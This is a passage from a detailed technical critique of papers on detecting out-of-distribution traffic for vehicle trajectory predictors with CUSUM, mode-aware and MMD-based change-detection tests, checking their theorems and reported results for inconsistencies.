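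| Intersection with signals | 0.50 |
| Merging from a ramp | 0.55 |
| Roundabout without signals | 0.87 |
| Intersection without signals | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian-heavy zone | 0.91 |

One version of the paper labels $p$ as the probability of staying in a mode, while another labels it as the probability of switching. Only the second label fits the accompanying text, which describes motorway modes as stable and urban modes as changing often. But the text also gives a value of about 0.05 for motorways, well below the two motorway values in the table.

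The switching probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the mixture weights. Each high-error spell lasts at least one step and involves at most two switches, so the share of steps with a switch can't exceed twice the high-error weight. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, that limit is 45%. Yet the roundabout, the intersection without signals and the pedestrian-heavy zone, which all draw on ApolloScape, have switches on 87% to 91% of steps. Individual scenes can differ from the dataset average, but the gap is large. A single $p$ is also not enough to describe the switching, because a two-mode HMM has one probability of entering the high-error mode and another of leaving it. If the two were equal, each mode would take up half the time.

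Guo and Su's plots can show switching that did not happen, because they label each error with the mode it most probably came from, without regard to the errors before and after it. If two equally common modes lie two standard deviations apart, this rule mislabels 16% of errors. The labels would then change on 27% of steps even while the true mode stayed the same.

### Mode-Aware CUSUM

The 2025 method, Mode-Aware CUSUM, keeps the two fitted components $f_0$ (low errors) and $f_1$ (high errors) apart, with weights $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$. For each new error $e_t$ it goes through these steps:

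1. Choose the mode $m$ for which $\pi_m f_m(e_t)$ is larger.
2. Compute the score $\ln\big(g(e_t)/f_m(e_t)\big)$, using only that mode's distribution as the normal one.
3. Estimate the spread $\hat\sigma_m$ of the last 50 errors in that mode and multiply it by a tuning constant $r_m$, which gives $d = r_m\hat\sigma_m$.
4. Compute $h = \dfrac{2}{d^2}\ln\dfrac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the tolerated probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss.
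5. Move the mode's threshold a tenth of the way from its old value towards $h$.
6. Add the score to the mode's own CUSUM statistic, with the usual floor at zero, and leave the other mode's statistic as it was. If the statistic reaches the threshold, raise the alarm and restart.

Step 2 protects the test in hard traffic. Near the high-error peak, the pooled $f$ is roughly $\pi_1 f_1$, so a test that uses it adds $\ln(1/\pi_1)$ to every score there. With a weight of 5.9%, this adds 2.8 per error, so three normal but high errors in a row add 8.5, enough to pass a threshold of 7. The addition is justified when high errors are scattered, because three in a row would then be unlikely. In a long spell of hard traffic, the test wrongly adds this amount at every step, and comparing with $f_1$ alone removes it.

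Guo and Su choose the mode from the current error alone, so that the method works whatever the order of the modes. They consider modes that stay fixed for a whole stretch of road, modes drawn independently at each step, Markov switching, and an arbitrary sequence with the right long-run proportions. If the switching follows a hidden Markov model, they suggest replacing step 1 with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of modes.

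Each mode's threshold adapts slowly and updates only when that mode is active. With smoothing of 0.1, it moves 65% of the way to a new $h$ in ten updates and 90% in 22. If 5.9% of errors belong to the high-error mode, filling that mode's window of 50 takes about 850 steps, so the high-error threshold would depend on its starting value for most of a short drive.

### A threshold that counts errors

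The formula for $h$ comes from Abraham Wald's theory of sequential tests, but in that theory $h$ is a number of observations. Wald's test decides in favour of the new behaviour when the summed log-likelihood ratio reaches $\ln((1-\beta)/\alpha)$. If the errors follow a bell curve whose mean moves up by $d$ standard deviations, the sum rises by an average of $d^2/2 per error. Dividing the boundary by that rate gives $h$, roughly the number of errors a test needs to reach the boundary after a change.

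Quality-control inspectors used the same expression to build a V-mask, a V-shaped template that they laid sideways over a plot of a cumulative sum. The expression gave the horizontal distance, in samples, from the newest point to the tip of the V. To convert this distance to a height, they had to multiply it by the slope of the arms. Mode-Aware CUSUM omits this conversion and compares the expression with a sum of log-likelihood ratios, which is a height.

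For $\alpha=\beta=0.05$ the logarithm is $\ln 19\approx2.94$, which would be Wald's boundary for any $d$. The formula gives very different thresholds. The table lists them with the guaranteed MTFA of $e^h$ steps for an ordinary CUSUM test with independent errors, and the approximate delay for a shift with a KL divergence of 0.5, as in the ten-error example.

| $d$ | $h$ | Guaranteed MTFA (steps) | Approximate delay (steps) |
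|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 17 billion | 47 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 361 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

The test therefore depends mostly on the spread and the tuning constant, and very little on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also depends on the units of the errors. A log-likelihood ratio has no units, but $d$ is a multiple of the spread, so recording the errors in centimetres instead of metres would make $h$ ten thousand times smaller.

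The threshold $h$ also moves in the wrong direction when errors get noisier. In Wald's formula, $d$ is the shift divided by the spread, so noisier errors require more observations. Here $d$ is proportional to the spread, so noisier errors lower the threshold. This can speed up detection once a failure has made the errors more variable, but the threshold also falls in a hard stretch of normal traffic. If the spread halves on an empty motorway, $h$ quadruples, and a small shift may then go unnoticed for a long time. In the first version, Guo and Su recommend a larger $r$ for the low-error mode to make it more conservative, although a larger $r$ lowers the threshold in this formula.

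That version also subtracts $d/2$ from every score. This subtraction is needed in a cumulative sum of raw deviations, but the log-likelihood ratio already includes it. In the ten-error example with $d=1$, the average score after the change is 0.5, so subtracting another 0.5 reduces it to zero. At a threshold of 5.9, the detection delay would grow from about 12 steps to about 50.

A designer can still use the method by ignoring the formula and searching for a pair of thresholds on recorded drives, but the stated $\alpha$ is not evidence about false alarms. The revised paper refers readers to the 2026 companion paper for a formal guarantee under switching modes. The theorem there concerns a different statistic, so no published proof covers Mode-Aware CUSUM.

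### Large errors that look like hard traffic

A failure raises the errors, but the method also treats high errors as a sign of the high-error mode. In the example with the city and the motorway, if the two modes are equally common, the test assigns every error above 1.2 metres to the high-error mode. A shift test for a rise of 0.8 metres in the low-error mode also gives positive scores only to errors above 1.2 metres. No error assigned to the low-error mode can therefore raise that mode's statistic, so it stays at zero.

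After a failure on the motorway, errors average 1.6 metres, and 84% of them are assigned to the high-error mode, where 1.6 metres is normal. Their average score is −1.4, so that statistic stays low too. The test avoids the false alarms that the motorway $f$ causes in normal city driving, but it misses the motorway failure because the errors are similar in size to normal city errors.

The weakness is smaller where the high-error mode is rare. When that mode has a weight of 5.9%, the test assigns an error to it only if the error exceeds 1.75 metres. About two thirds of the errors after the failure are still assigned to the low-error mode. Their average score is +0.85, and the low-error statistic reaches 7 in about 13 steps. With motorway driving given as an input, the test would need about four steps.

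Looking at several errors before choosing a mode prevents a single bad forecast from switching it. In a lasting failure, this only delays the switch, because a long run of 1.6-metre errors is strong evidence of a high-error mode. A high-error spell that lasts longer than such spells normally do on a motorway could reveal the failure.

### Comparing blocks of errors

The 2026 method looks for changes in the order of the errors as well as in their size, and it needs no assumed $g$. Guo and Su adapted it from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, by a group at the University at Buffalo that tested it on faults in electrical power systems. The name DC-MMD stands for data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy. It works as follows:

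1. Pair each error with the one before it, $x_t=(e_{t-1},e_t)$.
2. Collect the errors in separate blocks of $m=50$, each of which contains 49 pairs.
3. At the end of a block, compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its pairs, with distribution $\hat\mu$, and the reference distribution $\lambda^{(0)}$ of pairs in normal traffic.
4. Subtract an offset $\zeta$ from the MMD and add the result to a running total with a floor at zero. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds $b$.

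The MMD $D$ is defined through its square:

$$D^2(\hat\mu,\lambda^{(0)})=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y).$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are pairs drawn independently from the block, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are drawn the same way from the reference. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two pairs are. Guo and Su use a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.8, in the usual form $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/(2\times0.8^2))$, which is 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within the block and within the reference, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

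Suppose that errors take only the values 0 and 1, and that in normal traffic each value lasts a long time. Half the reference pairs are then (0,0) and half are (1,1), ignoring the rare steps at which the value changes. Now a block arrives in which the errors alternate, so its pairs are (0,1) and (1,0) in equal numbers. Two pairs that differ in both positions have a similarity of 0.210, and two that differ in one have 0.458. The average within the block is $\tfrac12(1+0.210)=0.605$, the average within the reference is the same, and every pair from the block differs from every reference pair in exactly one position. This gives

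$$D^2=0.605+0.605-2\times0.458=0.294,\qquad D=0.54.$$

A test on single errors would find nothing, because zeros and ones are equally common before and after. Other blocks give these values:

| Pairs in the block | $D$ |
|---|---|
| Half (0,0), half (1,1) | 0 |
| Three quarters (0,0), one quarter (1,1) | 0.31 |
| Half (0,1), half (1,0) | 0.54 |
| All (0,0) | 0.63 |

The second and fourth blocks can easily occur in normal traffic. A block that falls entirely within one easy spell differs more from the reference than the block with the changed order. If modes last for dozens of steps, as on motorways, blocks of 50 are too short to represent normal traffic, so the MMD varies widely from block to block.

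Guo and Su's model has one fixed set of switching probabilities for normal traffic and treats a change in them as an onset. But their fitted probabilities range from 0.15 to 0.91 in normal traffic. A monitor with a single reference would therefore raise a false alarm when the car moves from the city to the motorway, so the designer again needs a separate reference for each type of road. The MMD also measures only the size of a change and not its direction, so it can trigger an alarm just as easily when forecasts improve.

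### What the two theorems guarantee

Let $\lambda^{(1)}$ be the long-run distribution of pairs after the onset. Guo and Su's first theorem limits the delay:

$$\text{WADD}\le\frac{mb}{(\sqrt\delta-\sqrt a)^2}+\frac{m\sqrt\delta}{\sqrt\delta-\sqrt a},\qquad \delta=D(\lambda^{(1)},\lambda^{(0)})-\zeta,\qquad a=\sqrt{\frac{2-2\Delta+4R}{(m-1)(1-\Delta)}} .$$

The margin $\delta$ ($d$ in the paper) is how far the true change exceeds the offset, and $a$ limits the average error from describing a distribution with only $m$ observations. Guo and Su define $\Delta$ as the spectral gap of the chain of pairs in normal traffic and $R$ as the largest average squared kernel value. The bound makes sense only if $\delta>a$. The second theorem limits false alarms:

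$$\text{MTFA}\ge m\,e^{qb},$$

where $q>0$ depends on $a$ and $\zeta$ but not on $b$. Together the theorems say that the delay grows with the logarithm of the MTFA. This is what Guo and Su mean by order-optimal, and it allows a delay many times longer than the best possible one.

In the original, Zhang and colleagues define the constants $\lambda_P$ and $R_P$ differently, to describe how fast the chain approaches its long-run distribution. After $t$ steps, the probability of any set of states is within $R_P\lambda_P^t$ of its long-run value. Convergence is fast when $\lambda_P$ is small but slow when the spectral gap is small, so replacing $\lambda_P$ with the gap reverses the effect. For example, if two modes switch with probability 0.5, each step is independent of the last and blocks are as informative as possible, but the gap is 1, so the replacement makes $a$ infinite.

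With the original meaning, two modes that each switch with probability 0.05 have $\lambda_P=0.9$ and $R_P=0.5$, and blocks of 50 errors give $a=0.67$. None of the changes in the table above would then satisfy $\delta>a$. Reducing $a$ to 0.2 would require blocks of 551 errors. The bound is also loose. With $m=50$, $a=0.2$, $\delta=0.5$ and $b=1$, it allows 876 steps, although the total takes only about two blocks (100 steps) to rise from 0 to 1.

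The original bound includes another $m$ for the wait until the block containing the onset is complete. Guo and Su omit this term, although their algorithm also has to wait. At $m=50$, the wait can last up to 49 steps, yet the delays they report, mostly 16 to 21 steps, are shorter than a single block. They mention sliding-window updates in a note, which could explain such delays, but their theorems cover only non-overlapping blocks. In the Buffalo group's own experiments, every average delay is longer than the block.

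In those experiments, the detection delay depended strongly on the kind of change. In a simulated direct-current grid with blocks of five, a rise of five standard deviations in the disturbance's mean took 5.8 samples to detect, at one false alarm per 13,900 samples. A fourfold increase in its variance alone took 60 samples, at a similar false alarm rate. An earlier method, which uses overlapping blocks and so updates after every sample, was slower to detect the change in mean, taking 7.3 samples.

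### A reference made from limited data

Zhang and colleagues assume that a second stream of normal observations is available alongside the monitored one. They compare each block with a fresh reference block of the same length, so both blocks contain sampling error. In the delay bound, $a = a_P + a_Q$, where $a_P$ is the term for the reference and $a_Q$ is the term for the observations after the onset.

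A vehicle has no second stream of normal errors to compare against, so Guo and Su build one reference from recorded data and set $a_P$ to zero, as if they knew $\lambda^{(0)}$ exactly. The remaining term should then be $a_Q$, which depends on the traffic after the change, but their formula uses the constants of normal traffic. A designer can't calculate the correct bound without knowing how quickly the influence of past errors fades after the change.

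A fixed reference is also never exact, and its error affects every block in the same direction, so it does not average out as the errors of fresh reference blocks do. For modes that switch with probability 0.05, the same formula with 5,000 reference pairs gives an upper limit of 0.07 on the average error. The actual error may be much smaller, but this limit is larger than the offset of 0.05 that Guo and Su use.

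A test on pairs of successive errors can miss a change altogether, because two HMMs can produce the same distribution of pairs and differ only in longer sequences. Then $D(\lambda^{(1)},\lambda^{(0)})=0$, and no offset works. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the distribution of one error given the previous error changes. Guo and Su assume less, requiring only that the whole error sequences before and after the onset be distinguishable. Using three or more successive errors relaxes Zhang and colleagues' assumption but takes more computation.

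### An offset with no margin

The offset has to lie between the average MMD of normal blocks and the average after the onset. The average for normal blocks is above zero because 49 pairs never match the reference exactly. Guo and Su set $\zeta=0.05$ to give the statistic a negative drift, and they describe this value as the sample mean of the MMD on normal blocks. But subtracting the mean would make the drift on normal blocks zero, not negative.

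Without a downward drift, random variation alone eventually carries the total from the floor to the threshold $b$. If normal blocks are roughly independent and their MMD has standard deviation $s$, this takes about $(b/s)^2$ blocks, plus a little for overshoot. Doubling $b$ then makes false alarms only about four times rarer. Raising $\zeta$ by just half a standard deviation makes the time between false alarms grow exponentially with $b$ again, as Siegmund's approximation shows.

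| Threshold $b$ | MTFA with $\zeta$ at the mean (blocks) | MTFA with $\zeta$ at the mean plus $0.5s$ (blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| $5s$ | 38 | 940 |
| $10s$ | 125 | 141,000 |
| $20s$ | 450 | 3 billion |

The false-alarm theorem does not cover the case of zero drift, where $\zeta$ equals the mean of $D$ in normal traffic. Its proof requires a $q>0$ for which $\exp(q(D-\zeta))$ averages at most 1 in normal traffic. If $D$ varies at all, the average of the exponential is strictly greater than the exponential of the average, so with zero drift it exceeds 1 for every positive $q$.

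Zhang and colleagues require an offset above $2a_P$, which is at least 0.40 at $m=50$. If the reference were exact, an offset of $a_P$, or 0.20, would be enough. Their experiments use offsets between 0.04 and 0.55 with blocks of 5 to 15, all below the value required for those block sizes, so the condition is much stricter than necessary in practice. Their proof also has a gap, because it applies a bound on unusually large values of $D$ to ordinary values as well. As $q$ approaches zero, $\exp(q(D-\zeta))$ approaches 1, but their upper bound on its average approaches zero.

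A standard inequality for bounded quantities restores the result. With a kernel between 0 and 1, $D$ lies between 0 and $\sqrt2$. If $\zeta$ exceeds the average MMD of normal blocks by at least $\epsilon$, whichever mode a block starts in, then $q=4\epsilon$ satisfies the condition and the MTFA is at least $m\,e^{4\epsilon b}$. When $\epsilon$ is zero, this lower bound is only $m$, the length of one block.

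On the road the drift could even be positive. The blocks used to compute the mean also helped to form the reference, so they resemble it more than new blocks do. If the reference consists of 20 independent blocks, the MMD of a new block is about 5% higher than theirs. The difference may be larger for Guo and Su, because they learn their model of normal errors from the predictor's training data, which the predictor fits unusually well. Suppose new normal blocks average 0.06, $\zeta$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.4. The total then rises by about 0.01 per block and reaches the threshold after about 40 blocks, or 2,000 steps, of normal traffic.

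A designer can avoid this by estimating the mean and standard deviation of the MMD on drives not used to build the reference, then setting $\zeta$ at least half a standard deviation above the mean. One value of $\zeta$ is unlikely to suit every dataset, because the typical MMD depends on how spread out the errors are. For 49 independent pairs of bell-shaped errors, it is about 0.05 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and about 0.12 when they have a standard deviation of 1.

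### Exact tests for hidden Markov models

If the designer knows the HMM before and after the onset, there is no need for blocks or kernels. Let $q_t$ now be the probability that the next error comes from the high-error mode, given all errors so far. Let $h_L$ and $h_H$ be the error distributions of the two modes, $P_{LH}$ the probability of switching from low to high, and $P_{HH}$ the probability of staying high. The normal model gives the next error the density

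$$f(e_t\mid\text{past})=(1-q_t)\,h_L(e_t)+q_t\,h_H(e_t),$$

and after seeing the error the monitor updates the probability:

$$q_{t+1}=\frac{(1-q_t)\,h_L(e_t)\,P_{LH}+q_t\,h_H(e_t)\,P_{HH}}{f(e_t\mid\text{past})} .$$

The same two formulas with the changed parameters give $g(e_t\mid\text{past})$, and the logarithm of the ratio is the score of the generalised CUSUM described earlier. Fuh and Tartakovsky (2016) work through such a two-mode case with bell-curve errors in *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models*. They update the probabilities under both models with short recursions and show that Shiryaev's test is then nearly optimal.

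This calculation updates the probability of each mode over several errors, whereas Mode-Aware CUSUM assigns a mode after one. Suppose the modes are two standard deviations apart and switch with probability 0.05. After a long run of low errors, one error at the centre of the high-error mode raises the probability of that mode to 31%, a second to 78% and a third to 96%.

Fuh and Mei designed a recursive CUSUM-type test for two-mode HMMs in 2015. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the test needs models for both before and after the change, and few designers can specify an HMM for failures they have never recorded. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) relaxes this requirement by averaging over a family of possible post-change parameters, though the designer still has to choose the family. The paper's examples include a two-mode HMM.

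As with independent errors, the false-alarm guarantee requires only that the normal model be right. One could therefore pair an HMM fitted to recorded drives with a copy in which both modes are $\kappa$ higher. If the fitted HMM is accurate, the MTFA would be at least $e^b$ steps. Guo and Su did not include such a test among their baselines, though it uses the modes they found and needs only a few multiplications per error.

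Even this test has trouble detecting the failure on the motorway, because errors of 1.6 metres fit the normal model's high-error mode as well as they fit the other model's raised low-error mode. If both modes normally switch with probability 0.05 at each step, the errors require one unlikely switch under the normal model, which adds about 2.9 to the statistic. After that, the two models fit equally well, so the statistic stays well below a threshold of 7. If high-error spells on motorways are normally brief, ending with probability 0.3 at each step, each further high error adds up to 0.3, and the statistic could reach the threshold after about 13 more steps.

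## What the experiments did and found

In all three of its papers, the Northeastern group runs a trained predictor on recorded traffic, alters some of the observed positions to make its forecasts worse, and counts the steps until a monitor raises an alarm. The newest test in each paper performs best or close to best. But many of the figures contradict one another, and the altered traffic differs in important ways from traffic on an unfamiliar road.

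### Recordings and predictors

ApolloScape's trajectories come from one-minute camera and laser-scanner sequences, with cars, pedestrians and riders close together. NGSIM has 45 minutes of motorway traffic, mostly steady driving with some lane changes and merges. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes.

The two predictors, GRIP++ (2019) and FQA (2020), are several years old. GRIP++ won ApolloScape's 2019 competition. In 2025 Guo and Su kept its original setting, which ignores anyone more than 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a two-second gap is 30 metres behind the car ahead, so on a motorway GRIP++ often forecasts a car as if it were alone. FQA, or fuzzy query attention, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Guo and colleagues list positions and headings as the inputs of GRIP++ and positions alone as the input of FQA. Neither predictor uses a map. Each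 outputs a single path, so the experiments did not have to choose which of several candidate paths to score.

In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su still use the name FQA but cite a different work for it, one on transformer networks, so it is unclear whether the second predictor is the same in all three papers.

### How the experiments alter the traffic

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output as wrong as possible. The Northeastern group took its method from Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Let $x$ be a car's observed positions, $y$ its true future path, $h$ the predictor and $d$ the prediction error. The search looks for the changes $\delta$ that solve

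$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{within set limits on }\delta .$$

Such a search usually moves the observed positions a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, pulls back any position that breaks a limit, runs the predictor again and repeats.

In the first paper, Guo and colleagues altered one position in each history, out of six on ApolloScape, four on nuScenes and 15 on NGSIM. In 2026 Guo and Su allowed each point to move by up to a metre and kept speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within three standard deviations of the training average. They call these changes bounded but don't say whether they searched for the worst ones within the bounds.

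The researchers also don't specify which future they use as $y$. They describe changing only the history, so $y$ is probably the recorded future. If so, the altered car moves sideways and is back on its original path one step later.

A small change in one observed position can cause a much larger forecast error. Suppose a car drives straight on ApolloScape, and a simple rule forecasts its path by continuing the line through its last two positions. If the newest position is shifted half a metre sideways, the forecast drifts another half metre sideways at each step. Its six positions then lie 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 metres from the recorded path, and the average displacement error (ADE) rises from zero to 2.25 metres. If the car had actually moved half a metre sideways and stayed there, the ADE would be 1.75 metres.

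Guo and Su report that an average displacement of 0.55 metres raised GRIP++'s prediction error on ApolloScape by 2.26 metres. The simple rule's error rises about as much, even though the rule has no training data and so no traffic can be out-of-distribution for it. Much of the published rise may therefore come from extrapolating from a misplaced point, which would increase almost any predictor's error.

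If the researchers altered each forecast's history separately and kept the recorded future, the alterations can't all belong to one real drive either. The car's position at step 20 would be altered in the history for the forecast made at step 20 but unaltered in the future used to check the forecast made at step 19, and a real car can't be in both places. The result looks more like a fault in the tracking software that adds a new position error at every step than like a driver avoiding debris.

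### How much the errors rise

The first and third papers list the average ADE before and after the change. The 2024 percentages in this table are calculated from the listed errors.

| Predictor and dataset | ADE in the 2024 paper (m) | Rise | ADE in the 2026 paper (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, ApolloScape | 1.68 → 4.15 | 147% | 1.48 → 3.74 | 153% |
| GRIP++, NGSIM | 4.35 → 7.89 | 81% | 0.73 → 1.82 | 149% |
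| GRIP++, nuScenes | 5.82 → 8.16 | 40% | 1.12 → 2.71 | 142% |
| FQA, ApolloScape | 1.87 → 4.95 | 165% | 1.61 → 4.02 | 150% |
| FQA, NGSIM | 4.63 → 8.69 | 88% | 0.81 → 2.05 | 153% |
| FQA, nuScenes | 6.62 → 8.96 | 35% | 1.24 → 3.01 | 143% |
| Average | | 93% | | 148% |

Guo and colleagues reported an average rise of 148.8% in 2024, but the rows in their table average 93%. For the final displacement error (FDE), they reported an average rise of 176.2%, but the rows average 146%. The 2026 figures are consistent with their stated average.

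The root mean squared error (RMSE) falls in three of the six combinations, including FQA on ApolloScape, where it goes from 6.96 to 6.53 metres. Yet for that combination Guo and colleagues report a higher KL divergence when the monitor uses RMSE (1.75) than when it uses ADE (1.01), even though the average ADE more than doubles. That could happen only if the RMSE distribution changed shape considerably while its mean fell slightly, which does not fit their description of the changed errors as a shifted copy of the normal ones.

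The two predictors' results are also oddly similar. Guo and colleagues list 18 averages for each predictor, and 13 of FQA's are exactly 0.80 metres above the matching value for GRIP++. Separately trained networks would almost never produce this pattern, and the researchers don't explain it. Until they do, the FQA results only weakly confirm the GRIP++ results. These figures come from the 2025 manuscript, and anyone quoting them should check the later journal article.

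One printed formula has since changed. In the 2026 workshop version, Guo and colleagues no longer divide the FDE by the number of steps.

### Where the error streams come from

In the first paper's ApolloScape example, the change begins at step 490 and the alarm comes at step 504. A one-minute sequence at two steps per second contains 120 positions. Each scored forecast needs 12 positions, so a car that stays in view for the whole minute provides 109 errors. A stream of 504 errors must therefore join at least five sequences.

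Guo and colleagues report that they randomly selected 2,500 test scenes from each dataset. These must be shorter excerpts, since nuScenes has only 1,000 of what it calls scenes. To measure delays, the researchers ran 10,000 trials of each test. The slowest test needed an average of 50 errors per trial, or about 500,000 in all. If each excerpt provides one error, the trials must have either reused each error about 200 times or drawn new ones from the fitted distributions, but the researchers don't say which.

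In their 2025 paper, Guo and Su labelled the ApolloScape streams in their switching experiments synthetic. These streams are 3,000 steps long in the revised version. In their 2026 paper, they averaged over 500 runs but did not describe how they assembled the streams.

On a real drive, forecasts overlap, so their errors are correlated and changes in them appear gradually. Errors drawn independently or from unrelated excerpts lack both properties, so the published detection delays and false alarm rates are for a simpler problem than monitoring predictions on board a vehicle.

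### Three steps against fifty

The first paper compares three versions of CUSUM with two older rules, with thresholds set so that all five have the same mean time to false alarm (MTFA). The onset is at step 0 in every trial. These are the average delays for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, scored by ADE, along with the post-onset drift that Guo and colleagues report for each CUSUM version.

| Test | What it knows | Delay (steps) | Drift per step |
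|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM Mix | both mixtures, $f$ and $g$ | 3 | 1.98 |
| CUSUM Sinmix | $f$, and the mean and variance of $g$ | 5 | 0.95 |
| CUSUM Single | the mean and variance of both | 8 | 0.54 |
| Moving z-score | neither | 15 | – |
| Chi-square | both | 50 | – |

The order of the CUSUM versions agrees with the theory that less accurate distributions give a smaller drift and a longer delay. Guo and colleagues report that CUSUM Mix also had the best trade-off between delay and false alarms in every combination of predictor, dataset and error measure. Their claim of 95% faster detection is close to the 94% reduction in delay compared with the chi-square rule, but the reduction compared with the z-score is 80%.

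The paper doesn't state the shared MTFA beside these delays, so readers can't judge whether a three-step delay is good. The table does allow a rough estimate. Multiplying CUSUM Mix's delay by its drift gives a threshold of about 6, which guarantees an MTFA of at least about 400 steps if the errors are independent.

The z-score result suggests a much lower MTFA. If the onset only shifts or scales the errors, this rule can't distinguish a window of only changed errors from a normal one. With the onset at step 0 and no earlier errors in the window, its average delay of 15 steps would equal its MTFA, so all five tests would have an MTFA of 15 steps. If the window did contain normal errors from before the onset, the MTFA could be longer, but only if the rule almost never missed the change at first. With an MTFA of 1,000 steps, for example, an average delay of 15 steps means the rule initially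 missed the change in at most about one run in 70.

The example with the alarm at step 504 fits the table poorly. It uses the same predictor, dataset and error measure, with a threshold of 7. With a drift of 1.98, the statistic would reach that threshold in about four steps, but in the example it took 14. A drift of 0.54 would take 13 steps, so the plot may show CUSUM Single, though the caption doesn't name the version. For FQA, the expected delay is uncertain by a factor of five because the two KL divergences described earlier conflict.

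### Results with switching error modes

In the second paper, Guo and Su tested whether a separate threshold for each error mode helps when normal errors switch between low and high. They compared Mode-Aware CUSUM with Global CUSUM, which uses one threshold and one normal distribution throughout, under four patterns of switching on the synthetic streams. The first version of the paper reports the reduction in delay in both a table and the text.

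| Switching | Delay, Global → Mode-Aware (steps) | Reduction in the table | Reduction in the text | False alarm rate, Mode-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 12.5 → 8.2 | 34% | 87% | 0.12 |
| Independent | 10.9 → 7.0 | 36% | 80% | 0.14 |
| None after the start | 15.3 → 9.5 | 38% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Arbitrary | 13.8 → 8.9 | 36% | 77% | 0.15 |

According to the text, the method helps least when the mode never switches, as one would expect. According to the table, it helps most in that case, so the two must describe different experiments.

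The false alarm rates are a bigger problem. Guo and Su define this rate as the reciprocal of the MTFA, so a rate of 0.12 means a false alarm every 8.3 steps on average. A rule that raised alarms at random with probability 0.12 per step would have the same false alarm rate and an average delay of 8.3 steps. Under this definition, Mode-Aware CUSUM is no better than chance in the first two rows and worse in the other two. The column more probably gives the share of runs with a false alarm, which means little without knowing how long the normal part of each run lasted.

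In the revised version's new results, the worst-case average detection delay (WADD) under Markov switching falls from 18.7 to 11.2 steps, a reduction of 40%. For independent switching, Guo and Su report a gain of 14.6%, but the delays in the same table row give 6.5%. They also measured the delay as the test received less information about $g$, and it rose from 8.2 steps to 9.1 and then 12.4. The total increase is about 50%, which would be modest if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

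The false alarm rate is again unclear in the revision, which lists it as 0.034 beside an MTFA of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 steps. If 0.034 is the rate per step, the MTFA should be about 29 steps. If it is instead the share of normal 3,000-step streams with a false alarm, that share should be 63% to 92% for an MTFA in the listed range.

### What the AUROC measures

The second and third papers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen OOD sample a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare.

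| Method (2025 paper) | AUROC, GRIP++ | AUROC, FQA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of single samples (NLL) | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Gaussian mixture (lGMM) | 0.782 | 0.805 |
| Global CUSUM | 0.871 | 0.889 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.934 | 0.948 |

The AUROC of a sequential test can't replace a measured delay, because it depends on how long the streams continue after the onset. Suppose a statistic looks normal for the first 15 steps after the onset and exceeds every normal value from then on. Its AUROC is 0.85 if each stream has 50 steps after the onset and 0.985 if each has 500, although the delay is the same. Guo and Su don't state how long their streams run after the onset in this comparison, or whether they count each step or each whole stream as a sample.

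They also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the average share of flagged samples that are truly OOD as the threshold varies. The best values are only 0.111 for GRIP++ and 0.195 for FQA. At 0.111, about eight of every nine flagged samples are normal. This is partly because OOD samples seem to make up only about 1% of the test data. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD samples, and NLL, which is close to guessing on GRIP++, has an AUPR of 0.0075. Real OOD traffic is presumably rare too, so the low AUPR may be a better guide to what a driver would experience than the high AUROC.

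### Results of the distance-based test

The third paper tests DC-MMD, which compares blocks of prediction errors with those from normal traffic. Guo and Su report the AUROC for each dataset and the share of normal samples that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD samples.

| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, single errors | 0.74 / 57% | 0.69 / 65% | 0.62 / 73% |
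| CUSUM with Gaussian mixtures | 0.85 / 41% | 0.79 / 48% | 0.73 / 56% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 / 36% | 0.82 / 43% | 0.77 / 51% |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 / 24% | 0.89 / 31% | 0.84 / 39% |

DC-MMD performs best on every dataset, beating Mode-Aware CUSUM by 0.05 to 0.07. All the methods do best on motorways and worst in dense city traffic. Catching 95% of OOD samples still means flagging a quarter of normal samples on NGSIM and more than a third on ApolloScape. Guo and Su report that DC-MMD shortens the detection delay by roughly 15% to 35% at a comparable MTFA.

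The advantage disappears in the comparison closest to real use, where no test knows $g$. DC-MMD took 16.7 steps on average to detect the change, the shift test with $\kappa=2$ took 16.4, an ordinary CUSUM built for the wrong change took 25.8, and NLL took 32.6. Guo and Su give no margins of error. If delays vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 steps, each average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.45 steps, so the first two tests are indistinguishable. The shift test is much simpler, and neither the AUROC comparison nor the heavy-tail experiment included it. These results therefore give a designer little reason to prefer DC-MMD to the shift test, at least for changes that raise the errors.

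The heavy-tail experiment replaces bell-curve errors with errors from Laplace and Student-t distributions, which produce extreme values more often.

| Method | Bell curve (steps) | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
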